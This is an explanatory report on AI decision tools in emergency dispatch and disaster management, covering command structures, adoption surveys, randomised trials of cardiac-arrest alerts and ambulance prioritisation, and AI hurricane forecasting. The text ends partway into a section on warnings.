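# AI decision tools in emergency response: protocols, training and accountability

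## What are AI decision tools in emergency response, and where do they fit?

An AI decision tool in emergency response is software that uses machine learning or a language model to classify, predict, rank or recommend something that a responder or official acts on. Machine-learning software derives its rules from past examples, such as recordings of old emergency calls, rather than following rules that a person wrote. A language model is a machine-learning system that processes and generates text, like those used in chatbots. A typical tool analyzes the audio of an emergency call and warns that the patient may be in cardiac arrest. Others predict where a wildfire will be by nightfall, or compare satellite images from before and after an earthquake and mark the buildings that have probably collapsed.

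These tools are used in both emergency dispatch and emergency management. Dispatch staff make the same few decisions thousands of times a month, each within a minute or so, so a tool's error rate can soon be measured. Emergency management, the public work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters, is slower and less regular. A county may order one large evacuation in ten years, and nobody can rerun it without the software to see what would have happened.

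Both kinds of work follow protocols, which are written procedures that set out who does what, in response to which trigger and with what authority. Where an AI tool fits therefore depends on who holds authority when its output arrives, which is easiest to see by following one incident upward.

### Who decides, from the first call to federal help

When a driver in the United States calls 911 to report a grass fire beside a highway, a dispatcher (officially a telecommunicator) answers, judges how urgent the call is and sends help. Large centres split this job between a call-taker and a radio dispatcher, while in small ones the same person does both. The dispatcher asks scripted questions, picks a call type and a priority, and sends the engines that the computer-aided dispatch system proposes, or different ones. Agency chiefs approve the script in advance, as does a physician for medical calls,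 and the dispatcher decides within it what to send and how fast.

That authority ends at the scene, where the first officer to arrive, usually the captain of an engine, takes command by announcing it over the radio. That officer becomes the incident commander, who has authority over the response at the scene. American agencies do this in much the same way everywhere because of the National Incident Management System, a 2004 federal template that states and localities must adopt to get federal preparedness grants. Its on-scene part, the Incident Command System, is older. California fire agencies devised it after the 1970 fire season, when departments fighting the same fires had no common vocabulary or command structure. The commander sets the objectives and approves the action plan for each shift. A more qualified officer may take over later, but only through an explicit handover, so that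 everybody always knows who is in charge.

By evening the fire has crossed into a national forest and is moving towards a suburb. The fire department, the US Forest Service and the sheriff are now each legally responsible for part of the problem. They form a unified command, which agrees on one set of objectives while each agency keeps control of its own people.

Meanwhile the county opens its emergency operations centre, where officials from several agencies coordinate support during a disaster. Staff there find buses, open shelters, track down resources the commander has requested and try to build a shared picture of the situation. They do not normally direct crews. The county's emergency manager usually runs the centre but has less power than the title suggests. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND,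 describes emergency managers as "connectors and coordinators" in a system where other bodies bring most of the expertise, resources and authority. Elected officials have the power to declare a local emergency. Depending on state law, a governor, county executive, mayor or sheriff may order an evacuation. In practice the incident commander often recommends the evacuation, an official orders it and sheriff's deputies go door to door, so a fire-spread forecast may pass through several people before anyone leaves home.

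If the county runs out of resources, it asks the state for help. The governor can declare a state emergency, call out the National Guard and borrow crews from other states under a standing compact. If that is not enough, the governor asks the president for a declaration under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law. The declaration lets the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate federal help and pay much of the cost. The people who took charge at the scene, or their successors, generally stay in command of the fire even when state and federal help arrives.

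In Britain, an operator answers the 999 call and passes it to the control room of the police, fire or ambulance service. Each service commands its own staff at operational, tactical and strategic levels, which responders still call bronze, silver and gold. No single incident commander has authority over all the services. In a major emergency, their senior officers meet in a strategic coordinating group, usually chaired by a police officer. The group cannot issue orders, so its members give them within their own organisations. In the gravest cases, ministers meet in the Cabinet Office. If an AI tool recommended clearing a district, several British commanders would each have to accept the recommendation, whereas in an American incident it is fairly clear who should receive it.

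### What the tools do

Sorting AI decision tools by what they produce is more useful for identifying who relies on an output than sorting them by market, as vendors do. The product names below are examples from the inventory that Jensen and colleagues compiled without testing or ranking the products.

| Function | Typical output | Who acts on it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Smoke on a hillside camera | Dispatcher or duty officer | ALERTCalifornia |
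| Forecast | Fire perimeter in six hours | Incident commander, official with evacuation powers | Technosylva Wildfire Analyst |
| Classify | "Probable cardiac arrest"; "building destroyed" | Dispatcher; damage assessment team | xView2 (damage from imagery) |
| Rank | Properties in order of likely damage | Inspectors, logistics staff | ZestyAI |
| Recommend | Protective action for a flood of a given depth | Emergency manager, elected official | Google Flood Hub |
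| Summarise | Draft situation report | Operations centre staff | Juvare AI Assistant |
| Answer callers | Spoken reply on a non-emergency line | The caller | Voice agents |

In emergency response, ranking people or calls by urgency when help is limited is called triage. Responders did it long before computers.

Products often fit more than one row, and 78% of those in the RAND inventory serve two or more areas of emergency work. Many are AI features that vendors have added to mapping, alerting or operations-centre software that agencies already own, so an agency can acquire a decision tool through a routine update without anyone having decided to buy one.

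Four terms come up often in detection and classification. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a person or tool detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases, and it depends heavily on how rare the condition is. In an invented example, a centre handles 10,000 calls, 100 of them cardiac arrests, using a tool with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The tool catches 85 arrests and misses 15. It also raises false alarms on 3% of the other 9,900 calls, which is 297. So 85 of the 382 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of 22%. If only 20 of the 10,000 calls were arrests, about one alert in twenty would be real. A dispatcher who learns to ignore such alerts is behaving sensibly, but will sooner or later ignore a real one. The fourth term, automation bias, describes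 the opposite failure, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Advice and clerical help

Much of what agencies now buy as AI transcribes calls, translates them or drafts grant reports, rather than giving advice. A workable test of whether a tool gives advice is whether a different output would have led to a different action, such as sending another ambulance, evacuating another zone or leaving a call waiting. An authorised person who acts against a tool's advice is making an override, which somebody may later have to explain. If the output only saves typing, its errors are a nuisance but usually recoverable.

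The test gives awkward answers for summaries and translations. An assistant that condenses forty status updates into a paragraph for the operations centre filters what the reader will know, and a shelter left out of the summary may get no generator. Jensen and colleagues, who found such assistants appearing in operations-centre platforms, describe the change as a move from supplying data to supplying "synthesized judgment support". Similarly, a mistranslated symptom may lower the priority of a call.

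The other is the non-emergency line. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reported in August that short-staffed centres have begun to hand these calls to AI. In Boulder, Colorado, an agent named "Ashley", which runs on technology from the police supplier Axon, is to take the police department's non-emergency calls so that dispatchers have more time for urgent ones, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) described plans by Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre, to phase in a multilingual service. These systems are also triage tools, because some callers ring the wrong number or do not know that they have an emergency, and the AI has to detect those calls and pass them on with no dispatcher listening.

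Boulder also illustrates the difference between a deployer and a provider, which matters for responsibility. The police department is the deployer because it uses the system, and Axon is the provider because it built the technology. When something goes wrong, the deployer usually conducts the after-action review, a structured inquiry after an incident or exercise into what people did, why, and what should change.

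Most AI products for disasters still do not act on their own. In warning, protective action and evacuation, Jensen and colleagues found AI mainly in the early steps, where it detects the trigger, models the hazard or drafts the message, and in traffic analysis. Delivering the alert, issuing the order and moving people are still left to fixed rules or humans. Jeremy Greenberg, a senior adviser at Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, wants to keep roughly this division. For decisions about life and safety, Greenberg said in an interview for StateScoop's *Emergency management’s AI challenge isn’t technology — it’s implementation, new reports say*, "you absolutely still have to have a human making critical decisions". Few people in the field disagree. It is harder to establish how much of the decision remains with the human once software has chosen which facts they see. Randomised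 trials in dispatch rooms have begun to measure a small part of this.

### How far adoption has gone

*Survey* (Carey, 2026), published on EMS1, a trade site in Lexipol's media group, gives the most recent figure for American dispatch. In the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

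The 42% includes both centres that run AI on every call and centres that have only seen a vendor's demonstration, so actual use is at most 42% and possibly much lower. The headline counts centres, but the survey questioned individuals, and several respondents may work at the same large centre. The figure also does not separate transcription from advice on whom to send, though respondents' preference for using AI on routine tasks suggests that advice is the smaller part.

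Emergency management offices appear to be further behind, though the best figures are older. They come from the *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), which Argonne National Laboratory carried out with FEMA and three associations of emergency managers. Using the study's data, Jensen and colleagues report that AI was the least accessible of the eight technologies surveyed. Only 11% of offices, local and state alike, had an AI resource in-house. When outside help is included, 58% of state offices had some access, compared with fewer than a quarter of local ones. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Just 3% of states made AI resources available to local or tribal offices. Access may well have grown since, as Jensen and colleagues point out, but having access to a tool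 does not mean that an office relies on it during an emergency.

Small staffs explain much of this. More than half of the 1,689 local agencies that responded to the same study have one permanent full-time employee or none, ProPublica reported. In Saluda County, South Carolina, the emergency management director's team of six also looks after the county's IT department and a spay and neuter programme. An office like that has nobody to spare for testing a vendor's claims. The true share of very small agencies may be higher, because nearly 24% of local jurisdictions responded, according to the International Association of Emergency Managers (2025), and a one-person office is likely to leave a long questionnaire unanswered.

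Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues searched conference exhibitor lists, company databases and the web for AI-enabled emergency management products, partly with language models, and narrowed 1,892 candidates to 1,179 products from 717 companies. They sorted these into 45 task areas, with 20 in response, 16 in recovery and nine in preparedness. Response accounted for 53% of the products, recovery 36% and preparedness 12%. More than three-quarters of the response products were for monitoring the situation or coordinating the incident. The gaps included coordination between organisations, which is the main purpose of an operations centre.

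The total makes the market look somewhat larger than it is. A quarter of the products were built for emergency management, about another quarter had some record of use in it, and nearly half were general software that might be useful. One in five needs another product to work. Most need a continuous internet connection, which a hurricane can interrupt. Companies seldom publish prices, and 68% of them do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. Fewer than 1% of the products are claimed to follow either of the two main standards for governing AI. The inventory relies almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies, and is skewed towards firms with a strong online presence. Jensen and colleagues did not observe which agencies use which products, or whether the products work.

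For a companion study, *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), Greenberg and Anderson held workshops and interviews for Aspen Digital to learn what practitioners want from AI. The 49 participants came from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. Officials from 14 jurisdictions most often named public information and warning as the function most important to get right. They found situational awareness hardest, meaning keeping an accurate and current picture of the hazard and the response. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said a county official. Participants identified 40 uses for AI. Predictive analysis and synthesising information were the most popular, and planning was about half as popular. Participants worried about accuracy, privacy and the erosion of human knowledge and judgment, but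 few feared for their jobs because emergency management employs so few people.

Aspen Digital had brought the participants together to discuss AI, so the study is good evidence of what needs and worries exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Some participants worked with a language model that their organisation had approved. Others, or their staff, used chatbots through personal accounts for research, note-taking, translation and even incident action planning (drafting the commander's plan for the next shift). This use, which no inventory or procurement record would pick up, may be the study's most useful finding. Those who used personal accounts said they entered only public information, because they did not fully understand how the services stored their data. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) attributes that caution to unclear guidance from their organisations.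 Markle paid for both this study and RAND's, and is planning an education programme to increase responsible adoption.

Keeping confidential data out of a chatbot helps protect privacy but does not prevent wrong answers. Participants whose organisations had not yet approved any model told Greenberg and Anderson they feared that less experienced staff would miss an error in the output and pass it to their superiors as a recommendation.

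## Do dispatchers make better decisions when AI advises them?

Dispatchers made slightly better decisions with AI advice in one of the two randomised trials that have tested the question on live calls. In Copenhagen, software that detects cardiac arrests from callers' words identified more of them than dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise measurably more. In central Sweden, dispatchers who saw risk scores were somewhat better at choosing which waiting patient should get the next ambulance. Both trials measured dispatchers' decisions and could not show whether more patients survived as a result.

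### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes, and the caller is usually best placed to start them. But the dispatcher must first recognize the cardiac arrest over the phone. Copenhagen's emergency medical service serves 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. The nurses and paramedics who answer these calls first get six weeks of training in call handling and in coaching callers through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but they still miss more than a fifth of cardiac arrests.

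Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, used recordings of Copenhagen's emergency calls from 2014 to train and test software that detects cardiac arrests. A neural network turns speech into text, and a classifier uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. During a live call, the software updates the estimate every second, using everything said so far, and alerts the dispatcher if the probability crosses a preset threshold. The alert doesn't include reasons, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses this lack of explanation as its first example.

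In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested the software in a randomized trial on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible arrest, a random number generator assigned the call to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the system recorded the time of the alert but showed the dispatcher nothing. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once, but they were free to ignore it. They could not tell when a call was in the control group, because they also saw no warning when the software had not flagged the call.

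The trial randomised 5,242 calls, most of which turned out not to be cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues checked each call against the national cardiac arrest registry and excluded the false alarms. They also excluded some real arrests, such as those where the police had called for help or someone had started CPR before calling. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests, or 93.1%. Those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336, or 90.5%. If alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time (P = .15). Both groups took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest. Dispatchers began CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% of calls without, a difference that chance could also easily explain.

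On average, the software raised its alert about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, so the alert could have saved time. Dispatchers took 20 seconds from the alert to recognise the arrest when the warning was displayed, and 22 seconds when it was suppressed. They seem to have continued their questions at much the same pace whether or not the warning was on the screen.

Still, the trial left little room for improvement, which weakens it as evidence against alerts. Only calls that the software had flagged were eligible. When the software could recognise an arrest from the caller's words, an experienced nurse usually could too, which probably explains why the control group recognised 90.5% of arrests when dispatchers recognised only 77.5% across all calls. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a 10-point gain, the gap between software and dispatchers in their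 earlier work. With the control group at 90.5%, even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The published counts give a rough 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a gain that would be valuable to an emergency service.

The comparison excluded cardiac arrests that the software missed, although dispatchers may need the most help with those. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of recent dispatch research, describes a later analysis of the Danish system's errors. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, or language barriers, all of which also mislead human dispatchers.

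The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so months of seeing alerts may have made them better at recognizing cardiac arrests in the control group too. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this and say they should have given dispatchers more training on the tool. Their servers also had too little capacity and processed only three-quarters of incoming calls, though the downtime affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally.

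On recorded calls, the software had a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%. Machine-learning tools often do worse outside the laboratory, but in the trial this one was just as accurate on live calls, with figures of 85.0% and 97.4%. Dispatchers' performance still barely changed. A vendor's accuracy figures, even if honestly reported and taken from live calls, therefore cannot establish that a tool will improve decisions.

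### Why four in five alerts were false

Most of the software's alerts were false because cardiac arrests are so rare among emergency calls. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 (0.7%) were arrests. It detected about 943 of them, a sensitivity of 85.0%, and wrongly flagged about 4,366 (2.6%) of the other 167,939 calls, a specificity of 97.4%. So about 943 of 5,309 alerts were real, which matches the positive predictive value of 17.8% that Blomberg and colleagues report.

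| Approximate counts from the published rates | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests detected, of 1,110 | 943 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 167 | 250 |
| False alarms, of 167,939 other calls | 4,366 | 672 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 18% | 56% |

A gap of only 2.2 percentage points in specificity means more than six times as many false alarms here. During the 16-month trial, about five alerts a day appeared on screens across the whole centre, and about four of them were false. This may be one reason dispatchers paid the alerts so little attention.

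Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, and the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7% on 56,449. The 54 needs some care because it doesn't match the results for all 1,110 arrests, which come directly before it. In those results, the software's sensitivity was 7.5 percentage points higher than the dispatchers', which implies about 83 more arrests. Even 83 is a minimum, because it is a net difference and dispatchers presumably recognised some arrests that the software missed.

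The figure of 54 matches the number of arrests that dispatchers missed across the trial's two groups, 22 with the alert on screen and 32 with it suppressed, so it is a count out of 654 arrests. But the 1,519 ambulances come from the false alarms among all 5,242 randomised calls. Dividing 1,519 by 54 gives 28 extra emergency runs for each extra arrest recognised, which is too high. With 83 arrests, the ratio is about 18.

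Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free and what else they would be doing, and a service can change it by adjusting the alert threshold. Recognising a cardiac arrest also does not guarantee that the patient survives. The published analysis does not compare how the two groups handled false alarms, so it cannot show whether seeing a false alert led dispatchers to send ambulances that they would otherwise have held back.

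### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish trial known as MADLAD, in which the software had a different kind of task. The trial covered moments when one ambulance came free and at least two patients were waiting. Nurses had already judged that all of these patients needed an ambulance, but not an urgent one. The trial ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024, and also in neighbouring Västmanland for the last six months. Together the two regions have about half a million people and, at peak hours, 32 ambulances.

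The ambulance dispatcher first set aside cases that would be decided by something other than medical need, such as when one patient lived much closer or was lying outdoors in the cold. The dispatcher then ticked the remaining candidates on the screen and pressed a button. In the control group, the system calculated risk scores but hid them. In the other group, it marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. In both groups, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls, and together they decided who should go first.

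The scores came from gradient boosting, a technique that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. The model used 2,367 variables, mostly words from the nurses' notes and answers to their scripted questions. It predicted four outcomes: whether the crew would find something abnormal on first examination, whether they would treat the patient, whether they would drive to hospital with lights and sirens, and whether the patient would enter hospital within three days or die within thirty. The risk score was a weighted sum of these four predictions.

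Earlier results gave good reason to expect such scores to help. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) reported that an earlier version ranked past Uppsala patients by their hospital outcomes more accurately than nurses' priorities did. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores reached 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the outcome, and the nurses' priorities reached 0.51 to 0.66.

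The trial's researchers measured patients' need independently of the nurses and the model, using the National Early Warning Score. The score adds up points for abnormal pulse, breathing, temperature and other vital signs, which were taken when the ambulance crew arrived. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one who tied for it.

After exclusions, 1,245 of these decisions remained, involving 2,764 patients. Dispatchers with the risk scores got 68.3% right, against 62.5% for those without, so the tool improved about one decision in 17. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = .047), where 1 would mean no effect.

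Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, because many comparisons had only two patients and ties counted as correct. Nurses and dispatchers beat chance by only about 7 percentage points without the tool and by nearly 13 with it. These small margins are due less to a lack of competence than to the difficulty of judging over the telephone which of two moderately ill people is worse off.

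Dispatchers usually followed the advice, sending the ambulance to the model's choice 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% in the control group, where any agreement was coincidental. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following the model every time would have raised correct decisions from 68.3% to 72.2%. That difference comes entirely from the fifth of cases in which dispatchers overrode the tool, so in those cases their choice must have been right about 20 percentage points less often than the model's. However, the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and a nurse who has just spoken to a patient may know something that vital signs taken half an hour later do not capture.

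The colour coding did little to make dispatchers rely more on the model when it was confident. The colours were informative, since the model was right 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it was not, but dispatchers followed red markings 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%.

Spangler and colleagues also found that the tool seemed to speed up decisions. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the score and 202 seconds without it, presumably because a marked name shortened the discussion. They had not planned this analysis. If the result holds up, dispatchers in busy rooms may value the time saved as much as the gain in accuracy.

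The main result is fragile. The team had planned for 1,500 decisions but stopped early because one member had to finish a doctoral thesis. Some vital signs were missing, so the researchers filled the gaps with plausible values that a computer drew at random. They report that changing the starting number for those draws can make the result lose statistical significance.

Dispatchers may also have worked around the random assignment. They knew at once which group a case was in, and although the software returned repeat requests to the same group, a dispatcher who wanted to see the score could get around this by adding another patient to the comparison. In 350 cases, the dispatcher ran a new comparison before any ambulance had gone out, and 200 of these had started in the control group, more than chance would predict. The researchers excluded these cases, but the groups remained uneven, with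 660 decisions in one and 585 in the other. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, against "some concerns" for Copenhagen. Some of the Swedish dispatchers apparently made an extra effort to consult their tool, whereas Copenhagen's hardly reacted to theirs.

Whether AI advice helps probably depends on the task. A cardiac arrest alert has to pick out seven calls in a thousand, and acting on a false alert takes up an ambulance. In the Swedish trial, the choice was which waiting patient would get an available ambulance. A model moderately better than chance could improve that choice, and a mistake meant that the sicker patient waited longer, which often happened without the tool too. The same model might be useless or harmful for deciding which callers don't need an ambulance.

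### Promising models with little testing

Most other research concerns models that have never advised a dispatcher. Lee and colleagues searched for work published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18 studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch. Only the trials in Copenhagen and Sweden were randomised. Eleven studies built a model and tested it on past data from the same source. None of the eleven tested the model on independent data, such as data from another city, or checked its calibration (whether, for example, about 30 in every 100 calls that it scores at 30% turn out to be serious). Lee and colleagues rated all eleven at high risk of bias. They may have missed some newer tools because they excluded conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a broader review, also found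 few dispatch tools that researchers had evaluated prospectively.

Some of the headline results are less impressive when examined closely. Anthony and colleagues in South Africa reported 95% accuracy at predicting sepsis, heart attack and cardiac arrest from call transcripts, but they tested only 20 cases. In Taiwan, Chin and colleagues built a model to spot severe road injuries that was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. In Singapore, Wang and colleagues built a model that sorted patients into three levels of urgency with 60.8% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for call-centre staff, mainly because it overestimated urgency less often. However, it made the more dangerous mistake of underestimating urgency slightly more often than staff did, at 8.1% against 6.7%.

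Stroke is an obvious next target for dispatch software, because treatments that dissolve or remove a clot work best early and many symptoms are hard to hear. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a system on 2,980 recorded calls to the emergency medical centre in Bergen, Norway, 684 of them from stroke patients. A version of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, adapted to emergency calls, transcribes the conversation, and a language classifier estimates the chance of stroke from the transcript. A separate model estimates it from the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, which the centre could look up by national identity number during a call. The system combines the two estimates.

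The tool detected 80.6% of strokes and correctly left 79.6% of other calls unflagged. Of its alerts, 54.1% were real strokes, but comparing this with Copenhagen's 18% is misleading because the researchers had deliberately included many strokes, which made up 23% of the sample. Bergen's centre takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and its area recorded 1,303 strokes over 2018 and 2019. Even if every one of those patients had called, strokes would account for little more than 1% of calls. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 4% of alerts would be real strokes, or more than twenty false alarms for each stroke detected.

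Iversen and colleagues warn that their sample inflates this figure, but say their Norwegian model still appears to do better than an earlier Danish one. The Danish model, which used audio alone, had a sensitivity of 63.0% and a positive predictive value of 24.9% across more than 340,000 incidents. Under ordinary conditions, the Norwegian model would catch more strokes, but its alerts would be right far less often than the Danish model's. A higher threshold might reduce that difference, but the Norwegian team has not yet tuned theirs.

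The added medical history seems useful. Among 14 strokes that Bergen's operators had missed, the model detected six from the conversation alone and nine when it also had the records. It also correctly ruled out stroke in nine of 41 calls where operators had wrongly suspected one. These numbers are so small that they justify a larger study but not much more.

The study makes no overall comparison between the model and the operators because it is hard to measure how many strokes operators recognise, a problem across the field. Researchers usually rely on the code that operators enter for each call. In separate work, Iversen and colleagues found that this method gives a sensitivity of 63.4%, and that also reading the operators' free-text notes raises it to 76.8%, because operators had often suspected a stroke but entered a different code. A model that detects about 80% of strokes would look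 much better than operators against the first figure but only modestly better against the second. An agency needs to know how its dispatchers' performance was measured before it can judge a claim that AI outperforms them.

### No live trial of a language model yet

Both trials tested old technology. The Copenhagen software was trained on calls from 2014, and its trial ended before large language models were in general use. The Swedish model mostly counted words and word pairs in the nurses' notes, ignoring sentence structure. Current systems handle speech and language far better, so neither trial indicates how many arrests or strokes a modern model could detect. But the trials do test how professionals under time pressure act on advice from a machine. A better model might help a good deal if its alerts were right more often, but there is no obvious reason why it would eliminate the difficulty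 of getting professionals to act on them.

Lee and colleagues found only two studies centred on a large language model, and neither involved live calls. In one, Shekhar and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sets of four ambulance requests and asked it to choose the most urgent. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time overall. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous, but those are the cases where a dispatcher would least need advice.

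In the other study, *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one language model played the caller and another the dispatcher. Four physicians rated 100 of the simulated cases, and according to Lee and colleagues, the dispatcher model gave appropriate advice in 91%. A setup like this could be valuable for training, but it provides limited evidence about dispatch because a simulated caller does not drop the phone or shout at someone else in the room.

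Researchers at the University of California San Diego and several partner institutions tested ChatCPR, a language-model system that coaches bystanders through resuscitation, under somewhat more realistic conditions. They compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real 911 recordings. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps on a checklist, and dispatchers covered 85%. ChatCPR covered 99% of more advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions, and dispatchers covered 63%. General-purpose chatbots, tested on simulated emergencies, averaged 90% of the basic steps and 70% of the advanced ones.

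A gap of 36 points is large even for 12 calls, and software is plausibly better at reciting steps because it never leaves one out. But no bystander had to follow ChatCPR's instructions. The checklist scored what the instructor said, while the patient's chances depend on what the caller does. A dispatcher may also skip a refinement because the caller is barely coping with the basics. The researchers call for careful testing in real conditions and present the tool as support for dispatchers, not a replacement.

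Some emergency services have begun introducing AI before such tests have been done. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes the early stages of introducing a text-to-911 service that uses a language model for translation and advertises 55 languages. The paper is a case study rather than a trial. It identifies common misconceptions about such systems and urges researchers to explain their findings better to the public. Carey reported that many 911 centres in the United States are at least considering AI, but their managers have no randomised trial from an American dispatch centre to consult. The trials in Copenhagen and Sweden involved mostly nurses, who rarely answer emergency calls elsewhere. Spangler and colleagues think that a tool as good as theirs would help less highly trained staff more, which is reasonable but untested.

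Another trial of cardiac arrest alerts may eventually help answer this question. The Heart Foundation's *Professor Karen Smith*, last updated in April 2022, describes a randomised trial of AIDE, a tool that alerts call-takers when an arrest is likely. The trial is in the Australian state of Victoria, where call-takers have historically failed to identify more than a fifth of arrests. Safer Care Victoria's *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest* says the ambulance service leads the state's work on such software, with Monash University and the emergency call authority as partners. Lee and colleagues, who searched up to 8 August 2026, found no published results from the trial.

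## What has AI been shown to do in disaster warning, evacuation and damage assessment?

The best evidence for AI in disasters comes from hurricane forecasting. In 2025, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm paths about as well as US government forecasters did, and sometimes better. There is far less evidence that AI has led officials to warn or evacuate people sooner, and almost none that it has saved lives.

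Product announcements and news stories tend not to distinguish between the claims that a model is accurate, that it changed decisions and that it reduced deaths, but each needs its own evidence. Comparing a model's predictions with what happened is enough to show that it is accurate. Showing that it changed decisions requires knowing what officials would have done without it. An accurate model may change very little, as the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen suggest. Showing that a model reduced deaths is harder still, because people may ignore a prompt warning or find the road blocked.

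### Forecasting the hazard

A conventional weather model predicts the weather by solving physics equations from observations of the atmosphere, which requires a supercomputer. An AI weather model starts from the same conditions but applies patterns learned from decades of past weather, and runs much faster. Both predict a hurricane's track (where its centre will go) and intensity (its strongest sustained winds) for the next several days. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center in Miami weigh many such models and issue an official forecast every six hours, which coastal emergency managers use.

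The center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025, and it grades its own forecasts in public. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, compared the official forecasts and the main models with the path and strength that analysts reconstructed after each storm. They express the result as skill, the percentage by which a forecast beats a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms:

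skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In the Atlantic, official forecasts of a storm's position 48 hours ahead were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles (99 km). Their skill was 72%, meaning this error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which must therefore have been about 190 nautical miles.

| 2025 season | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Track | DeepMind slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead | DeepMind better than the official forecast from 48 to 120 hours ahead |
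| Intensity | Official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours, about equal otherwise | DeepMind the best single model up to 48 hours, then behind specialised hurricane models |

The comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, when DeepMind's model was not yet available. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that forecasters began using AI output as guidance during the season, so the official forecasts in the comparison may partly reflect DeepMind's model.

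The scores cannot show how much that advice helped. The center's Pacific track forecasts set accuracy records from one to five days ahead, but the baseline's errors were also 5–15% smaller than usual at most lead times, which suggests that the storms were easier to predict. Track forecasts were also improving long before these models arrived. Atlantic track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over a couple of decades. Hogsett says the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model. That is true for the three seasons to 2025 combined, but the center's own figures show it was not true for tracks in 2025 alone.

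A model that predicts a hurricane's track well may still predict its intensity badly. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European weather centre's AI model beat even the official track forecast in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. The centre's conventional model had little or none either, so the weakness is not unique to AI. DeepMind's intensity forecasts have held up in a second season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that they had kept pace with the official ones by 6 September 2026, although a consensus forecast that combines several models did better than both.

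### Deciding to warn

The hurricane center issues watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge on the coast, and warnings about 36 hours before. Local officials decide whether to order an evacuation.

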